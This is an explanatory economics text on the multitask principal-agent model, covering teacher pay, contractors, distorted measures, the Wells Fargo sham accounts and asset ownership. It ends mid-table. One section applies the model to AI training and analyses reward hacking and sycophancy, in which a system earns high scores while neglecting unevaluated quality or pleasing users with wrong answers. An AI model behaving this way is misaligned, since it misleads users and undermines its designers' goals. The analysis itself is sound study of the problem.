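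The table gives the best commission for K11 = K22 = 1, rσ² = 1 and p1 = 1. The last column shows how much the commission raises total surplus above its level under a fixed wage.

| | α1 | Effort on basic skills, e1 | Effort on higher-order thinking, e2 | Gain over a fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks, K12 = 0, p2 = 1 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Substitutes, K12 = 0.5, p2 = 1 | 0.286 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
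| Complements, K12 = −0.5, p2 = 1 | 0.857 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Substitutes, K12 = 0.5, p2 = 3 | −0.286 | 0.62 | 1.19 | 0.10 |

When the tasks are unrelated, the school pays the one-task commission of 0.5. When they are substitutes, each extra unit of basic-skills teaching reduces the other kind by half a unit, and the commission falls to 0.286. When they are complements, a test-based commission also encourages teaching the test does not cover, so the school pays a higher commission than it would for basic skills alone.

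Supporters and opponents of test-based pay could therefore both be right, about different teachers or subjects. K12 may be negative for a teacher whose pupils reason better once they know their arithmetic, but it is positive for one who has to choose each afternoon between a practice test and a class debate. The formula doesn't show which case is more common, and economists have run experiments with teachers' pay to find out how teachers respond.

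### Why the baseline matters

The formula for α1 does not contain the baseline, but it relies on it when the tasks are substitutes. If the cost function were centred on zero, the second row of the table would have e1 = 0.38 and e2 = −0.19, but effort cannot be negative. The teacher would do no higher-order teaching with or without the commission, so the school would pay a commission of 0.5 for basic skills, as if the other task did not exist.

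In one-task models, economists usually assume that an agent does no work without incentive pay. Holmström and Milgrom explain that this assumption is harmless because the amount of work the agent would do anyway does not affect the best contract. With several tasks, the assumption can matter a great deal, since a commission on one task may draw effort away from work the agent would have done without incentive pay.

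### Negative commissions and commissions of exactly zero

In the last row of the table, the untested task is worth three times as much as the tested one. An extra unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 1 to the school but displaces half a unit of the untested task, worth 1.5, so the school loses 0.5. The best commission is therefore negative, which means the school pays the teacher less when his pupils score higher. With the one-task commission of 0.5, total surplus would be 0.625 lower than under a fixed wage.

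If a school paid a teacher a negative commission on test scores, he could raise his pay by telling pupils to leave questions blank, which would take him no effort and teach them nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the agent can freely reduce measured performance, a negative commission is useless and the principal's best choice is exactly zero. With K12 = 0.5, a fixed wage is then the best linear contract whenever p2 is at least 2.

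More precise tests would not change this. With σ² = 0, the formula becomes α1 = p1 − p2K12/K22, which is still zero or negative if p2 is at least 2. The school refuses to reward test scores because it does not want the teacher to spend more time raising them, not because of risk.

### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 gives conditions under which a fixed wage is best even if measured performance cannot be reduced at will. For example, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel her house. Task 1 is finishing on time, which she can measure. Task 2 covers things she values but cannot measure, such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice.

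The proposition makes two strong assumptions. First, the tasks are perfect substitutes, so the contractor's cost c(E) depends only on his total effort E = e1 + e2. The cost is lowest at some positive total T, the amount of work he would do without any incentive. Second, the unmeasured task is essential. The homeowner's benefit B increases with both efforts but is zero if e2 is zero. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract has no commission, even if the contractor is risk neutral.

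The proof compares a fixed wage with a positive and a negative commission.

With α = 0, the contractor chooses T, the total that minimises his cost. He does not mind how he divides it, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions. She picks the division that maximises B, and the surplus is that maximum minus c(T).

With α > 0, the contractor earns extra pay for an hour spent on punctuality but nothing extra for an hour spent on anything else, though both take the same effort. He therefore puts all his effort into task 1, which reduces e2 to zero, and B with it. His effort cost is at least c(T), since T minimizes c, and there may be a risk premium as well. The surplus is therefore lower than under the fixed wage by at least the whole benefit of the job.

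If α < 0, the contractor does nothing for punctuality and spends all of T on the other task. The homeowner could have asked for the same division under the fixed wage and paid no risk premium, so a negative commission cannot be better.

Suppose B = 2√(e1e2), c(E) = ½(E − 2)² and r = 0. Under a fixed wage, the contractor does one unit of each task, and the surplus is 2. A commission of 0.1 raises his total effort to 2.1, but he spends all of it on meeting the deadline, so the benefit falls to zero and the surplus to −0.005. A commission of 0.001 would also reduce the benefit to zero.

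The homeowner cannot sell the enterprise to a risk-neutral contractor, as a principal could in the one-task model. She lives in the house and keeps the benefit of good work, and she cannot tie his pay to that benefit because there is no measure of it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the proposition to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Contracts in commercial construction commonly do reward it, and there the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation: homeowners often change the design during the work, which would nullify any agreed deadline. The contrast between the two industries fits both explanations. Piece rates in manufacturing give the proposition somewhat better support, since factories that use them often also monitor quality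 carefully, as the model predicts.

### Equal incentives for perfect substitutes

Suppose the homeowner did have some measure of care and attention, such as an inspector's score. The contractor still works on both tasks only if both pay the same at the margin. His marginal cost is c′(E) whichever task he works on, so

α1 = c′(E) = α2

If the commission were higher on one task, the agent would drop the other. When task 2 can't be measured, its commission, α2, is zero, so the commission on task 1, α1, must also be zero to keep him from neglecting task 2.

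The same condition spreads the effect of a bad measure from one task to the other. Let p be the value of one more unit of total effort when the homeowner divides it as she likes, and k the rate at which marginal cost rises. If the errors are independent, the best common commission is

α = p/(1 + rk(σ1² + σ2²))

Let r = k = p = 1 and suppose that the employer can measure punctuality exactly. Both commissions are 0.8 if the error variance of the inspector's score is 0.25, and 0.2 if it is 4. As the variance grows without limit, both approach zero, even though the employer still measures punctuality exactly. According to Holmström, one of the main lessons of the multitask model is that an employer may offer no incentive even for a perfectly measured activity because other parts of the job are hard to measure.

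### From close substitutes to perfect ones

The teacher formula gives a moderate commission when K12 = 0.5, whereas the contractor should get none at all. Letting K12 approach 1 connects the two results, because the teacher's cost then approaches ½(e1 + e2 − 2)², the cost function in the contractor example. With the other numbers as in the table and p2 = 1,

α1 = (1 − K12)/(2 − K12²)

The commission is 0.084 at K12 = 0.9 and 0.0098 at K12 = 0.99, and it reaches zero at K12 = 1.

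The formula, however, gives the best contract only among those under which the teacher works on both tasks. At K12 = 0.9 the school could instead pay 0.5 and let him stop teaching higher-order thinking. He would do 2.4 units of basic-skills teaching, and the total surplus would be 2.055, compared with 2.022 under the formula's contract. With constant marginal values, a unit of one task fully makes up for a unit of the other, so the school loses little when he specialises.

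When the two tasks are close substitutes, the school could give up the untested task and pay a strong incentive for the other. It can't do this if the untested task is essential. For example, if the benefit is 2√(e1e2) instead of e1 + e2, the marginal values at the baseline are the same, but the benefit is zero if either effort is zero. The best commission at K12 = 0.9 is then about 0.009, well below 0.084, because dividing the same total effort unevenly now lowers the benefit. The commission is therefore near zero when the tasks are close substitutes and the untested one is essential.

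The limit also requires equal marginal values. With p2 = 3, the formula would give a commission approaching −2 as K12 approaches 1 and would require negative effort on basic skills. Equal values are the natural case for perfect substitutes, though, because a principal who can direct a fixed amount of effort moves it towards the more valuable task until the marginal values are equal, as long as she wants some of both.

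Perfect substitution is a simplification, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that it excludes complementary tasks. They also note that in a closely related model of employment, a general quadratic cost function would not necessarily give a commission of exactly zero. The more general prediction is that incentives should be weak when an important task has no measure and is a close substitute for the measured one.

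### Unpaid effort and indifferent agents

Proposition 1 would be of little practical interest if the contractor did no work without incentive pay. With T = 0, a fixed wage brings no effort, and a commission brings effort only on punctuality. The benefit is zero either way, so the homeowner would not hire him under any linear contract. The model therefore explains fixed wages only in jobs where people do a reasonable amount of work without incentive pay. They may enjoy the work up to a point, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest. Fear of dismissal or hope of promotion could have a similar effect, but the proposition does not model either.

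The assumption that the contractor is indifferent between the tasks is more delicate. Suppose each unit of care costs him 0.01 more than a unit of punctuality. On a fixed wage he would spend all his time on punctuality and ignore the homeowner's instructions. A commission of −0.01 on punctuality would make him indifferent again, and she could then direct his work as before. If punctuality cost him 0.01 more than care, the right commission would be +0.01. The best commission is exactly zero only if he has no preference, but it stays close to zero if his preference is slight and the homeowner knows about it.

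Preferences are harder to deal with when the principal does not know them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study two measured tasks. One type of agent has the cost ½(e1 + λe2)², with λ slightly above 1, and so finds task 1 easier. The other type finds task 2 easier by the same factor. Under equal commissions, each type does only his easier task. A principal who knew the agent's type could pay λ times as much for the harder task, which would make him willing to work on both. If she does not know his type, she could offer two such contracts and let him choose, but he would pick the one that pays more for the task he finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of linear contracts with known commissions can get both types to work on both tasks.

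One proposal is that the principal commit to a random draw that decides which task will carry the higher commission. The agent does not know the result when he chooses his efforts, so if he is risk averse enough, he protects himself by working on both tasks. The draw also exposes him to more risk, which the principal has to pay him to bear, so it is worthwhile only if she values balanced effort highly enough.

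### Ways to keep stronger incentives

A principal who cannot routinely measure a task may still be able to inspect it occasionally. Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposes that she audit the less tangible task only when performance on the visible one is high. For example, a school would assess the rest of a teacher's work only if his test results were good. Good results give the agent a chance to earn more from the second task, so effort on one task makes effort on the other more rewarding. The tasks become complements in the agent's utility, and strong incentives are possible again. The scheme requires that an audit can reveal something useful, whereas the contractor model assumes that no measure of quality exists.

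The principal can also choose whom to hire. In *misaligned agents* (2026), she appoints a manager who cares more than she does about the poorly measured side of the job. His preference offsets the commission's pull toward the well-measured side, so she can offer a stronger incentive there than she could offer a manager who shared her priorities. Similarly, a school could hire teachers who love class debates and reward them for test scores. The 1991 model leaves out this possibility because it takes the agent's tastes as given.

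Incentives can also be weak because the principal does not know how risk averse the agent is. Meng and Tian (2011), in *Multi-task Incentive Contract and Performance Measurement with Multidimensional Types*, assume that the agent knows his own risk aversion r and the principal knows only its distribution. She offers a menu of contracts, and a less risk-averse agent may claim to be more risk averse to get better terms. To discourage this, she lowers the commission intended for every type except the least risk averse. If r is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, an agent with r = 2 gets the commission that the ordinary formula would give for r = 3. With cσ² = 1 and an output value of 1, his commission falls from 0.33 to 0.25. The tasks in this example do not interact, and each has its own measure, so a low commission is not by itself evidence that the job includes an important task nobody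 can measure.

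## Performance measures that differ from what the principal values

A test score leaves out part of a teacher's work, but the school values the part it covers. Other measures also rise when the agent does things that are of no use to the principal. For instance, a bank that pays its staff for each new account also pays for accounts that nobody uses. Such a measure is distorted, meaning that it rewards the agent's efforts in different proportions from those in which the principal values them. If the proportions are the same, the measure is congruent.

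### The formula for one distorted measure

Suppose the agent's efforts are worth

B(e) = p1e1 + p2e2

to the principal. She cannot base pay on B, perhaps because she will learn it only years later. All she has is

x = g1e1 + g2e2 + ε

where gi is the amount that one more unit of effort on task i adds to the measure, and ε has variance σ². The test score is the special case g = (1, 0).

Under the contract w = β + αx, a unit of effort on task i earns the agent αgi. He works on each task until its marginal cost equals this reward, so Ke = αg and his efforts are e = αK⁻¹g. A prime after a vector means that we multiply its entries by those of the vector that follows and add the results, so p'g = p1g1 + p2g2. In this notation, the total surplus is

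S = αp'K⁻¹g − ½α²g'K⁻¹g − ½rα²σ²

The first term is the value of the agent's efforts, the second is their cost and the third is the risk premium. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α* = p'K⁻¹g/(g'K⁻¹g + rσ²)

The numerator is the principal's benefit from one unit of commission. With g = (1, 0), the formula reduces to the one for the untested teaching task.

If the tasks do not interact and each has the cost ½ei², K is the identity matrix and drops out. We can then picture p and g as two arrows with lengths |p| and |g| and an angle θ between them:

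α* = |p||g|cos θ/(|g|² + rσ²)

Without risk, this becomes (|p|/|g|)cos θ, which Gibbons (2001) derives in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. He calls |p|/|g| scaling and cos θ alignment. Scaling is a matter of units. If the firm records sales in cents instead of dollars, g is a hundred times as long and the commission per cent is a hundredth of the commission per dollar. Alignment matters more. The cosine is 1 when p and g point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case a commission pays for effort that brings the principal nothing on balance.

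### Manipulation without risk

In an example by Holmström, the principal values only the first of two activities, but the agent can raise the measure equally well with either. He calls the second activity manipulation. With p = (1, 0), g = (1, 1), unit costs and no noise, the formula gives

α* = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5

The agent does half a unit of real work and half a unit of manipulation. The real work is worth 0.5 and the total effort cost is 0.25, so the surplus is 0.25. The first best is one unit of real work and no manipulation, with a surplus of 0.5. The loss of 0.25 arises even without risk. Half of it comes from too little real work and half from the cost of the manipulation. The principal bears the whole loss, because the agent accepts the job only if his pay covers his total effort cost, including the cost of manipulation.

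At a commission of 1, the agent would do the first-best amount of real work but just as much manipulation, and his total effort cost would equal the whole benefit. A slightly lower commission reduces manipulation while losing almost none of the net benefit of real work.

Holmström allows that the agent may dislike manipulation on moral grounds, which we can treat as a higher cost. If manipulation costs him ½me2², the best commission is m/(1 + m). With m = 4, the commission rises to 0.8 and the surplus to 0.4. A firm can therefore offer stronger incentives if it makes cheating harder or hires people who are reluctant to cheat.

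### Telling distortion from noise

The one-task model also gives a commission of 0.5 and a surplus of 0.25 when the measure is noisy but cannot be manipulated and r = c = σ² = 1. The results match because the risk premium in that model is α²/2, the same as the cost of manipulation here, so the principal faces the same calculation.

Budde separates the two problems by splitting the surplus into three factors. For equal and independent costs,

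S = ½|p|² × cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²)

The first factor is the first-best surplus. The second, congruity, is the fraction of that surplus that remains when the agent is risk neutral. The third, precision, is the fraction of the remaining surplus that is left once he has to bear risk. Budde adapted the congruity factor from George Baker's 2002 paper *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, which uses the cosine itself. The table applies the formula to p = (1, 0) with r = 1 and, where there is noise, σ² = 1.

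| Measure | Commission α | Congruity | Precision | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = e1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| x = e1 + ε | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| x = e1 + e2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| x = e1 + e2 + ε | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The contracts in the second and third rows look the same, but the problems behind them need different remedies. Averaging many independent readings reduces noise but not distortion. The problem in the second row disappears if the agent is risk-neutral, because he can buy the enterprise for a fixed fee. In the third row, he would be buying the right to the measure and would keep manipulating it. Giving the agent close control over the measure does not help either. Holmström observes that employees like their pay to depend on accounting figures they can control, such as costs, but that these figures are often only part of the value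 they create.

Gibbons credits Baker with showing that a measure can correlate highly with the principal's benefit and still be a poor basis for incentive pay. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, while earnings reflect only the managers' short-run actions. In the extreme case, the benefit is e1 plus a shock and the measure is e2 plus the same shock. If the shock is large, the correlation is close to 1, but p'g and the best commission are both zero.

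The same distinction was already important in Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In its model, the agent is risk neutral and makes only one kind of effort, but before choosing how much to make, he learns how much it will add to the measure and to the principal's benefit. For example, a salesperson may know that a particular customer would sign today and cancel next month. Effort in each situation then acts like a separate task, so the formula for α* still applies. The commission should be high if effort raises the measure in the same situations where it raises the benefit.

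### Why a distorted measure is sometimes better

Among equally precise measures, a less congruent one can give a higher surplus than the most congruent one. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics...*, compared measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, |g|²/σ², and proved that a congruent measure is sure to give the highest surplus only if all tasks are equally costly and independent of each other.

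A distorted measure can yield a larger surplus than a congruent one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose p = (1, 1), r = 1 and the costs are ½e1² and 2e2², so the marginal cost of the second task rises four times as fast. The congruent measure g = (1, 1) with σ² = 2 yields a surplus of 0.240, while the distorted measure g = (1, 0.4) with σ² = 1.16 yields 0.275. The agent responds weakly to pay for the second task, so giving that task its full weight in the measure adds considerable risk but little effort.

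Budde obtains a similar reversal when tasks are complements. In his example, the principal values only task 1, but some work on task 2 makes task 1 easier. If r is greater than 2, a measure that rewards both tasks beats a congruent one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Both reversals depend on risk aversion, because a congruent measure brings the first best for a risk-neutral agent, whatever his costs.

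### Adding a second, noisier measure

Firms usually have more than one performance measure. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994), extended the analysis to several measures, each of which may respond to several tasks. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), in *Balancing Performance Measures*, describe the resulting contract as a compromise between the congruity of the overall measure and the risk that the agent bears. They found that making a measure more sensitive to the agent's effort need not raise its weight in the contract, even if it is perfectly congruent.

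To see when a second measure helps, suppose the principal already pays the best commission α on x, and consider adding a small commission α2 on a new measure x2 = h1e1 + h2e2 + ε2, whose error is independent of the first. The new commission changes the agent's efforts by α2K⁻¹h. One more unit of effort on task i is worth pi and costs the agent αgi, so the gain is

α2(p − αg)'K⁻¹h

As in the one-task model, a small commission on the second measure adds almost nothing to the risk premium. The second measure is therefore worth using whenever (p − αg)'K⁻¹h is not zero, however noisy the measure is. If the expression is negative, the commission should be negative too, and noise affects only the size of the commission. This argument leaves out the cost of collecting the data, which in practice would rule out many measures that would otherwise get a very small weight.

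In the manipulation case, p − αg is (0.5, −0.5), so the agent does too little real work and too much manipulation. A second measure is useful if it responds differently to the two activities. Suppose an inspector can assess only the real work, so that x2 = e1 + ε2, where ε2 has variance v. The table shows the best contracts for r = 1.

| | v = 0.25 | v = 1 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus using only x = e1 + e2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
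| Surplus using only the inspector's score | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Surplus using both | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Commission on x | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Commission on the inspector's score | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A principal who could choose only one measure would prefer the distorted one once v exceeds 1. Even then, adding a small commission on the inspector's score raises the surplus, because she can reduce the commission on x, and with it the manipulation, without losing real work. The contracts of car-dealership managers seem to follow this pattern. According to *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), firms appear to add measures to balance incentives across tasks.

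### The sham accounts at Wells Fargo

Holmström's example of manipulation is the American bank Wells Fargo. Its branch managers had strong incentives to cross-sell, or persuade existing customers to buy further products such as credit lines. The business grew and was very profitable. As the bank tightened its sales goals and checked performance daily, some managers began to open accounts for customers without telling them.

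In the model's terms, e1 is genuine selling and e2 is opening sham accounts. Even an exact count of new accounts would include both, so better counting would not have solved the problem. The sham accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost customers an estimated $2.50 each. By the time of Holmström's lecture in December 2016, the bank faced $185 million in penalties, about 70 times what it had earned from the accounts. Thousands of employees had resigned or lost their jobs, and the chief executive had resigned. Holmström thought the bank's largest loss by far was the damage to its reputation.

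Manipulation at Wells Fargo harmed the bank, so p2 should be negative. With p = (1, −d) and the other numbers as before, the best commission is (1 − d)/2. If a sham account does half as much harm as a genuine sale does good, the commission falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.06. If it does as much harm as a sale does good, the bank should pay no commission.

The model fits the case only roughly. The bank set sales goals, which create pressures that a constant commission does not. The model also does not explain why a bank known for its prudence kept such incentives for so long, because a principal in the model knows g and would have foreseen the sham accounts when she chose the contract.

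### AI systems trained on a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, the designer supplies a reward function that scores behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system to score higher. The score stands in for what the designer wants, much as a sales figure does for an employer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared a faulty reward function to an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every action and circumstance. Both can have gaps because people did not foresee something, but a contract may also omit what a court could not verify, and a reward function may omit what the designer does not know how to teach. They concluded from the multitask model that training a system only on a measurable task may make it worse at an unmeasurable one. They argued by analogy and left the formal modelling to others.

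In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) model a designer who uses several copies of the same language model and can reward only coarse features of an output. No single reward will produce certain outputs, but they prove that the designer can sometimes obtain them by giving the copies different rewards and combining the results. For instance, copies told to look for papers on different topics can jointly produce a balanced reading list.

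Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, stay closer to Holmström and Milgrom. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Their main result rests on four axioms: the quality of an output has several dimensions, the evaluation has fewer, the system's effort responds to the evaluation, and total effort is limited. They add that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the quality dimensions, with diminishing returns to effort on each. Writing pi for the designer's true value of dimension i and gi for its weight in the reward, the system's weight is

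λgi + (1 − λ)pi if the evaluation covers the dimension, and (1 − λ)pi if it does not

The system has partly adopted the designer's objective. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour instead of that objective.

Their Proposition 1 states that, compared with the best use of the same total effort, the system puts no more effort into any dimension outside the evaluation, and less if both allocations put some effort into every dimension. It also states that the system's overall allocation differs from the ideal and is worth less to the designer. Suppose there are two dimensions of equal value, each yielding quality 2√e from effort e, and two units of effort to divide. The ideal is one unit each, for a value of 4. If the reward covers only the first dimension, with g1 = 1 and λ = 0.5, the system puts 1.6 units into the first dimension and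 0.4 into the second, for a value of 3.79.

The proof shows that unevaluated dimensions lose effort because their weight is low relative to their value. The claims about the whole allocation also require positive effort on every dimension. If one dimension is so valuable that the ideal allocation puts all effort into it, and the evaluation covers that dimension, the system may also put all its effort there.

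A more important reservation concerns the axiom that evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality. In the pay model, x = p1e1 + p2e2 is a single number that depends on two tasks, and paying a risk-neutral agent on it achieves the first best. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score can guide effort in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled, but this does no harm if that direction is p. Distortion in their model comes from the assumption that the evaluation omits some valuable dimensions, not from the number of scores. The assumption is plausible for most AI systems, since nobody knows how to write down everything a user values, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from evaluation being finite.

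Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, the system's weight on a dimension divided by that dimension's true value. Designers can often compute the reward weights from the program that assigns the scores, whereas an employer has to guess g. Designers still have to estimate the true values, p, by asking experts or users. The index could help predict sycophancy, in which a system tells users what they want to hear. If human raters cannot tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the reward will put too much weight on pleasing the user.

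The index works less well as a test of whether a dimension gets too much effort. Total effort is fixed, so a dimension's share depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. If g1 is 0.8 in the example, the first dimension has an index of 0.9 but gets 1.53 units of effort instead of the ideal 1. This contradicts one of their corollaries, according to which an evaluated dimension with an index below 1 gets less effort than the ideal.

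A second proposition applies to systems that use many tools. Each pair of tools may bring a new way to go wrong, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools, from 45 pairs with 10 tools to 4,950 with 100. With a fifth axiom to this effect, Wang and Huang prove that the share of quality dimensions covered by the evaluation falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. They also conclude that distortion grows, but Proposition 1 does not establish the link between coverage and distortion that this conclusion needs, because the many uncovered dimensions might be unimportant.

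The competition between tasks and the neglect of anything unmeasured both come from the 1991 paper. The term (1 − λ)pi corresponds to the work that a teacher or contractor in that paper would do without a commission. But Wang and Huang's system earns no wage, is not risk-averse and cannot turn the job down, and its evaluation contains no noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe pay as both allocating risk and rewarding work, and the AI version keeps only the reward.

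Leaving out wages and the participation constraint is reasonable for a system that needs no compensation, but it also removes the trade-off that determines α*. In the pay model, a commission makes the agent work more, and the principal accepts some manipulation in return. In Wang and Huang's model, total effort is fixed and a reward can only redistribute it. The designer would do best with λ = 0, where the system already shares her objective and needs no reward. Their proposition shows how a partial reward misdirects such a system, but a designer cannot use it to decide how strongly to train on an imperfect score. Because the model has no noise, it also gives her no reason to rely less on an unreliable score than on an exact one.

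## Asset ownership, outside work and the division of tasks

An employer can protect a task that nobody can measure by lowering the commission on sales. The employer can also let the salesperson keep the customers he wins, forbid him to sell other firms' products, or hire a second person to look after customer relations. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the 1991 model to study all of these. As with the home contractor, an agent's cost depends only on his total effort, and in most cases it is lowest at some positive total T.

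### Who should own the asset

A van driver earns money today by making deliveries, but his driving and maintenance also affect the van's resale value. The firm can count deliveries, but it has no good measure of how well he treats the van. Assets are so hard to value that accountants generally use their historical cost.

Let B(e1) be the expected value of current output and V(e2) the expected change in the value of the asset. The contract can depend on output, x = B(e1) + ε, but not on the asset's value. Whoever owns the asset receives V(e2) plus a random error with variance σV². Holmström and Milgrom call the agent an independent contractor if he owns the asset and an employee if the principal does.

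Their Proposition 2 assumes that both tasks matter, in the sense that the unpaid total effort T, divided well between them, yields a larger surplus than any amount of effort on one task alone. The best employment contract then pays a fixed wage, and whenever contracting is better than employment, the contractor receives a positive commission. More risk aversion or more noise favours employment.

The proof treats an employee like the home contractor, because he gains nothing from the asset. If he received any commission on output, he would neglect the asset, and the surplus would be at most what one task alone can yield. On a fixed wage, he divides his time T as his employer asks, which by assumption gives a larger surplus.

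A contractor without a commission has the opposite bias. He works only on the asset, because he keeps its value, and he bears its risk. The parties would do better with an employee on a fixed wage, so contracting can be worthwhile only with a commission on output. If neither output nor the asset is risky, a commission of 1 gives the contractor the full value of both tasks, and he chooses the first-best efforts, which an employee never does. Risk reduces the contractor's advantage because he needs a premium for bearing it, while an employee on a fixed wage bears none.

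Suppose B(e1) = 2√e1, V(e2) = 2√e2, C(E) = ½(E − 2)² and r = 1, with the same error variance for output and the asset's value. An employee on a fixed wage does one unit of each task, for a surplus of 4. With a variance of 0.25, the best commission for a contractor, who owns the asset, is about 0.86 and the surplus is 4.18, so the agent should own the asset. With a variance of 0.5, the contractor's best commission is 0.78 but the surplus is only 3.97, so employment is better. Employment becomes the better choice at a variance of about 0.47, where the commission drops from 0.79 to zero. A small difference in risk can therefore lead to a large difference in how people are paid, and Holmstrom and Milgrom see such a jump between fast-food franchisees and the salaried managers of similar restaurants.

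Noise in the asset's value affects who should own it but not how large a contractor's commission should be. A contractor owns the asset and bears this risk whatever his commission, so it reduces the surplus by a fixed ½rσV². With a general quadratic cost function, an employee's commission need not be zero, but it is always smaller than a contractor's.

Some tasks, such as promoting a new product that will take years to sell, benefit only the principal. A contractor would spend no time on them, so employment becomes more attractive as these tasks become more valuable.

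Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that risk aversion is not essential to their explanation, so it can also cover an independent sales agency that is a large firm with little reason to fear the risk in one contract. If the principal's benefit is poorly observed, incentives can be costly even when the agent is risk-neutral, as in the case of manipulation.

### How this differs from other theories of the firm

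To explain why some transactions take place inside firms and others in markets, economists often rely on asset specificity, meaning investments that are worth little outside one business relationship. Holmström and Milgrom's model does not require such investments. In it, ownership matters even if contracts cover everything the parties can observe and courts enforce them perfectly, because no contract can depend on the asset's value.

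Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, simplifies the argument by assuming that the agent is risk-neutral and that the effort costs of his two tasks are independent. Output is e1, the asset's final value is e2, and effort costs ½e1² + ½e2². If the performance measure is e1 + e2, an employee with a commission of 1 chooses the first-best efforts, which yield a surplus of 1. If the measure is e1 alone, an employee would neglect the asset, so the agent should own it.

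Choosing the wrong owner reduces the surplus to 0.75 in the first example and to 0.5 in the second. In the first, a contractor's best commission is only 0.5, because the measure also rewards care of the asset, which he already has a reason to provide. An employee can therefore have a stronger commission than a contractor. The prediction of weak incentives inside firms holds only when tasks compete for effort and the measure leaves out the asset.

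Gibbons's main criticism is that ownership in this theory changes what the agent receives but not what he can do. Owners normally also decide how to use an asset and who else may use it. These control rights are central to the property-rights theory associated with Oliver Hart, in which ownership determines how the parties bargain over whatever their contract leaves open. For example, the driver who owns his van can take it to a competitor, but Proposition 2 does not include this possibility.

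### Which outside activities to allow

Many offices ban personal telephone calls, although a few calls would do little harm. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule that limits them to 2 per cent of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal can either forbid each private activity or let the agent do as much of it as he likes.

Let e be the agent's effort for the principal, worth p per unit to her, and zk the time he spends on private activity k. That time gives him a benefit vk(zk), which rises at a falling rate. The principal observes x = e + ε, and the agent chooses his time to maximise

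αe + Σvk(zk) − C(e + Σzk)

where the sums cover the activities she allows. If he does some of everything, he works until

α = C′(e + Σzk) and α = vk′(zk)

The first condition fixes his total effort, and the second fixes the time he spends on each private activity. Neither depends on which other activities she allows. If the principal bans an activity without changing the commission, all the time it took therefore goes to her task. She should allow it if its benefit to the agent is at least what she would gain from that time:

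vk(zk) ≥ pzk

The agent's private benefit matters to the principal because the agent will accept lower pay for a job that allows such activities.

A higher commission makes this condition easier to meet. The agent stops a private activity when another hour of it is worth only α to him, although that hour would be worth p to the principal if he spent it on the job. He therefore spends too long on the activity when α is far below p. As α rises, he drops the least valuable hours first, so the average value of the remaining hours rises. By Proposition 3, an agent with a higher commission should have more freedom to pursue private activities.

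The rule can forbid the more valuable of two activities if the agent would spend too much time on it. Suppose p = 1 and α = 0.5, so an hour in the principal's task yields 1 and earns the agent a commission of 0.5. One hour of private correspondence is worth 1.5 to him, and further time on it is worth nothing. He spends one hour on it, and the principal should allow it because 1.5 exceeds the 1 she loses. Trading shares is worth more to him for any given amount of time, with the first hour worth 1.6 and each of the next five worth 0.6. He trades for all six hours because 0.6 exceeds his commission. His benefit is 4.6, but the same six hours would yield 6 in the principal's task, so she should ban trading.

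### The best commission when the agent has outside activities

For a given set of allowed activities, the total surplus is

S = pe + Σvk(zk) − C(e + Σzk) − ½rα²σ²

When α rises slightly, the agent moves some time to the principal's task. Each unit of e brings p, and at his chosen efforts it costs him α, either in added effort cost or in lost private benefit. The derivative of the surplus is therefore

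(p − α)(de/dα) − rασ²

Setting it to zero gives the formula in Proposition 4:

α = p/(1 + rσ²/(de/dα))

If no private activities are allowed and the cost is quadratic, de/dα equals 1/c and the formula is the one for a single task. With private activities, e responds more strongly, because a higher commission both lengthens the agent's total working time and draws time away from his own business. If −vk″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit of activity k falls, then

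de/dα = 1/C″ + Σ1/(−vk″)

A stronger commission thus justifies giving the agent more freedom, which in turn justifies a stronger commission. For example, let p = 1 and C(E) = ½(E − 2)², and let one private activity have the benefit 1.4z − ½z². If allowed, the agent spends 1.4 − α on this activity, and its average benefit per unit of time is 0.7 + α/2. The principal should therefore allow the activity if α is at least 0.6. Allowing it doubles de/dα from 1 to 2.

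| | rσ² = 0.25, allowed | rσ² = 0.25, forbidden | rσ² = 2, allowed | rσ² = 2, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
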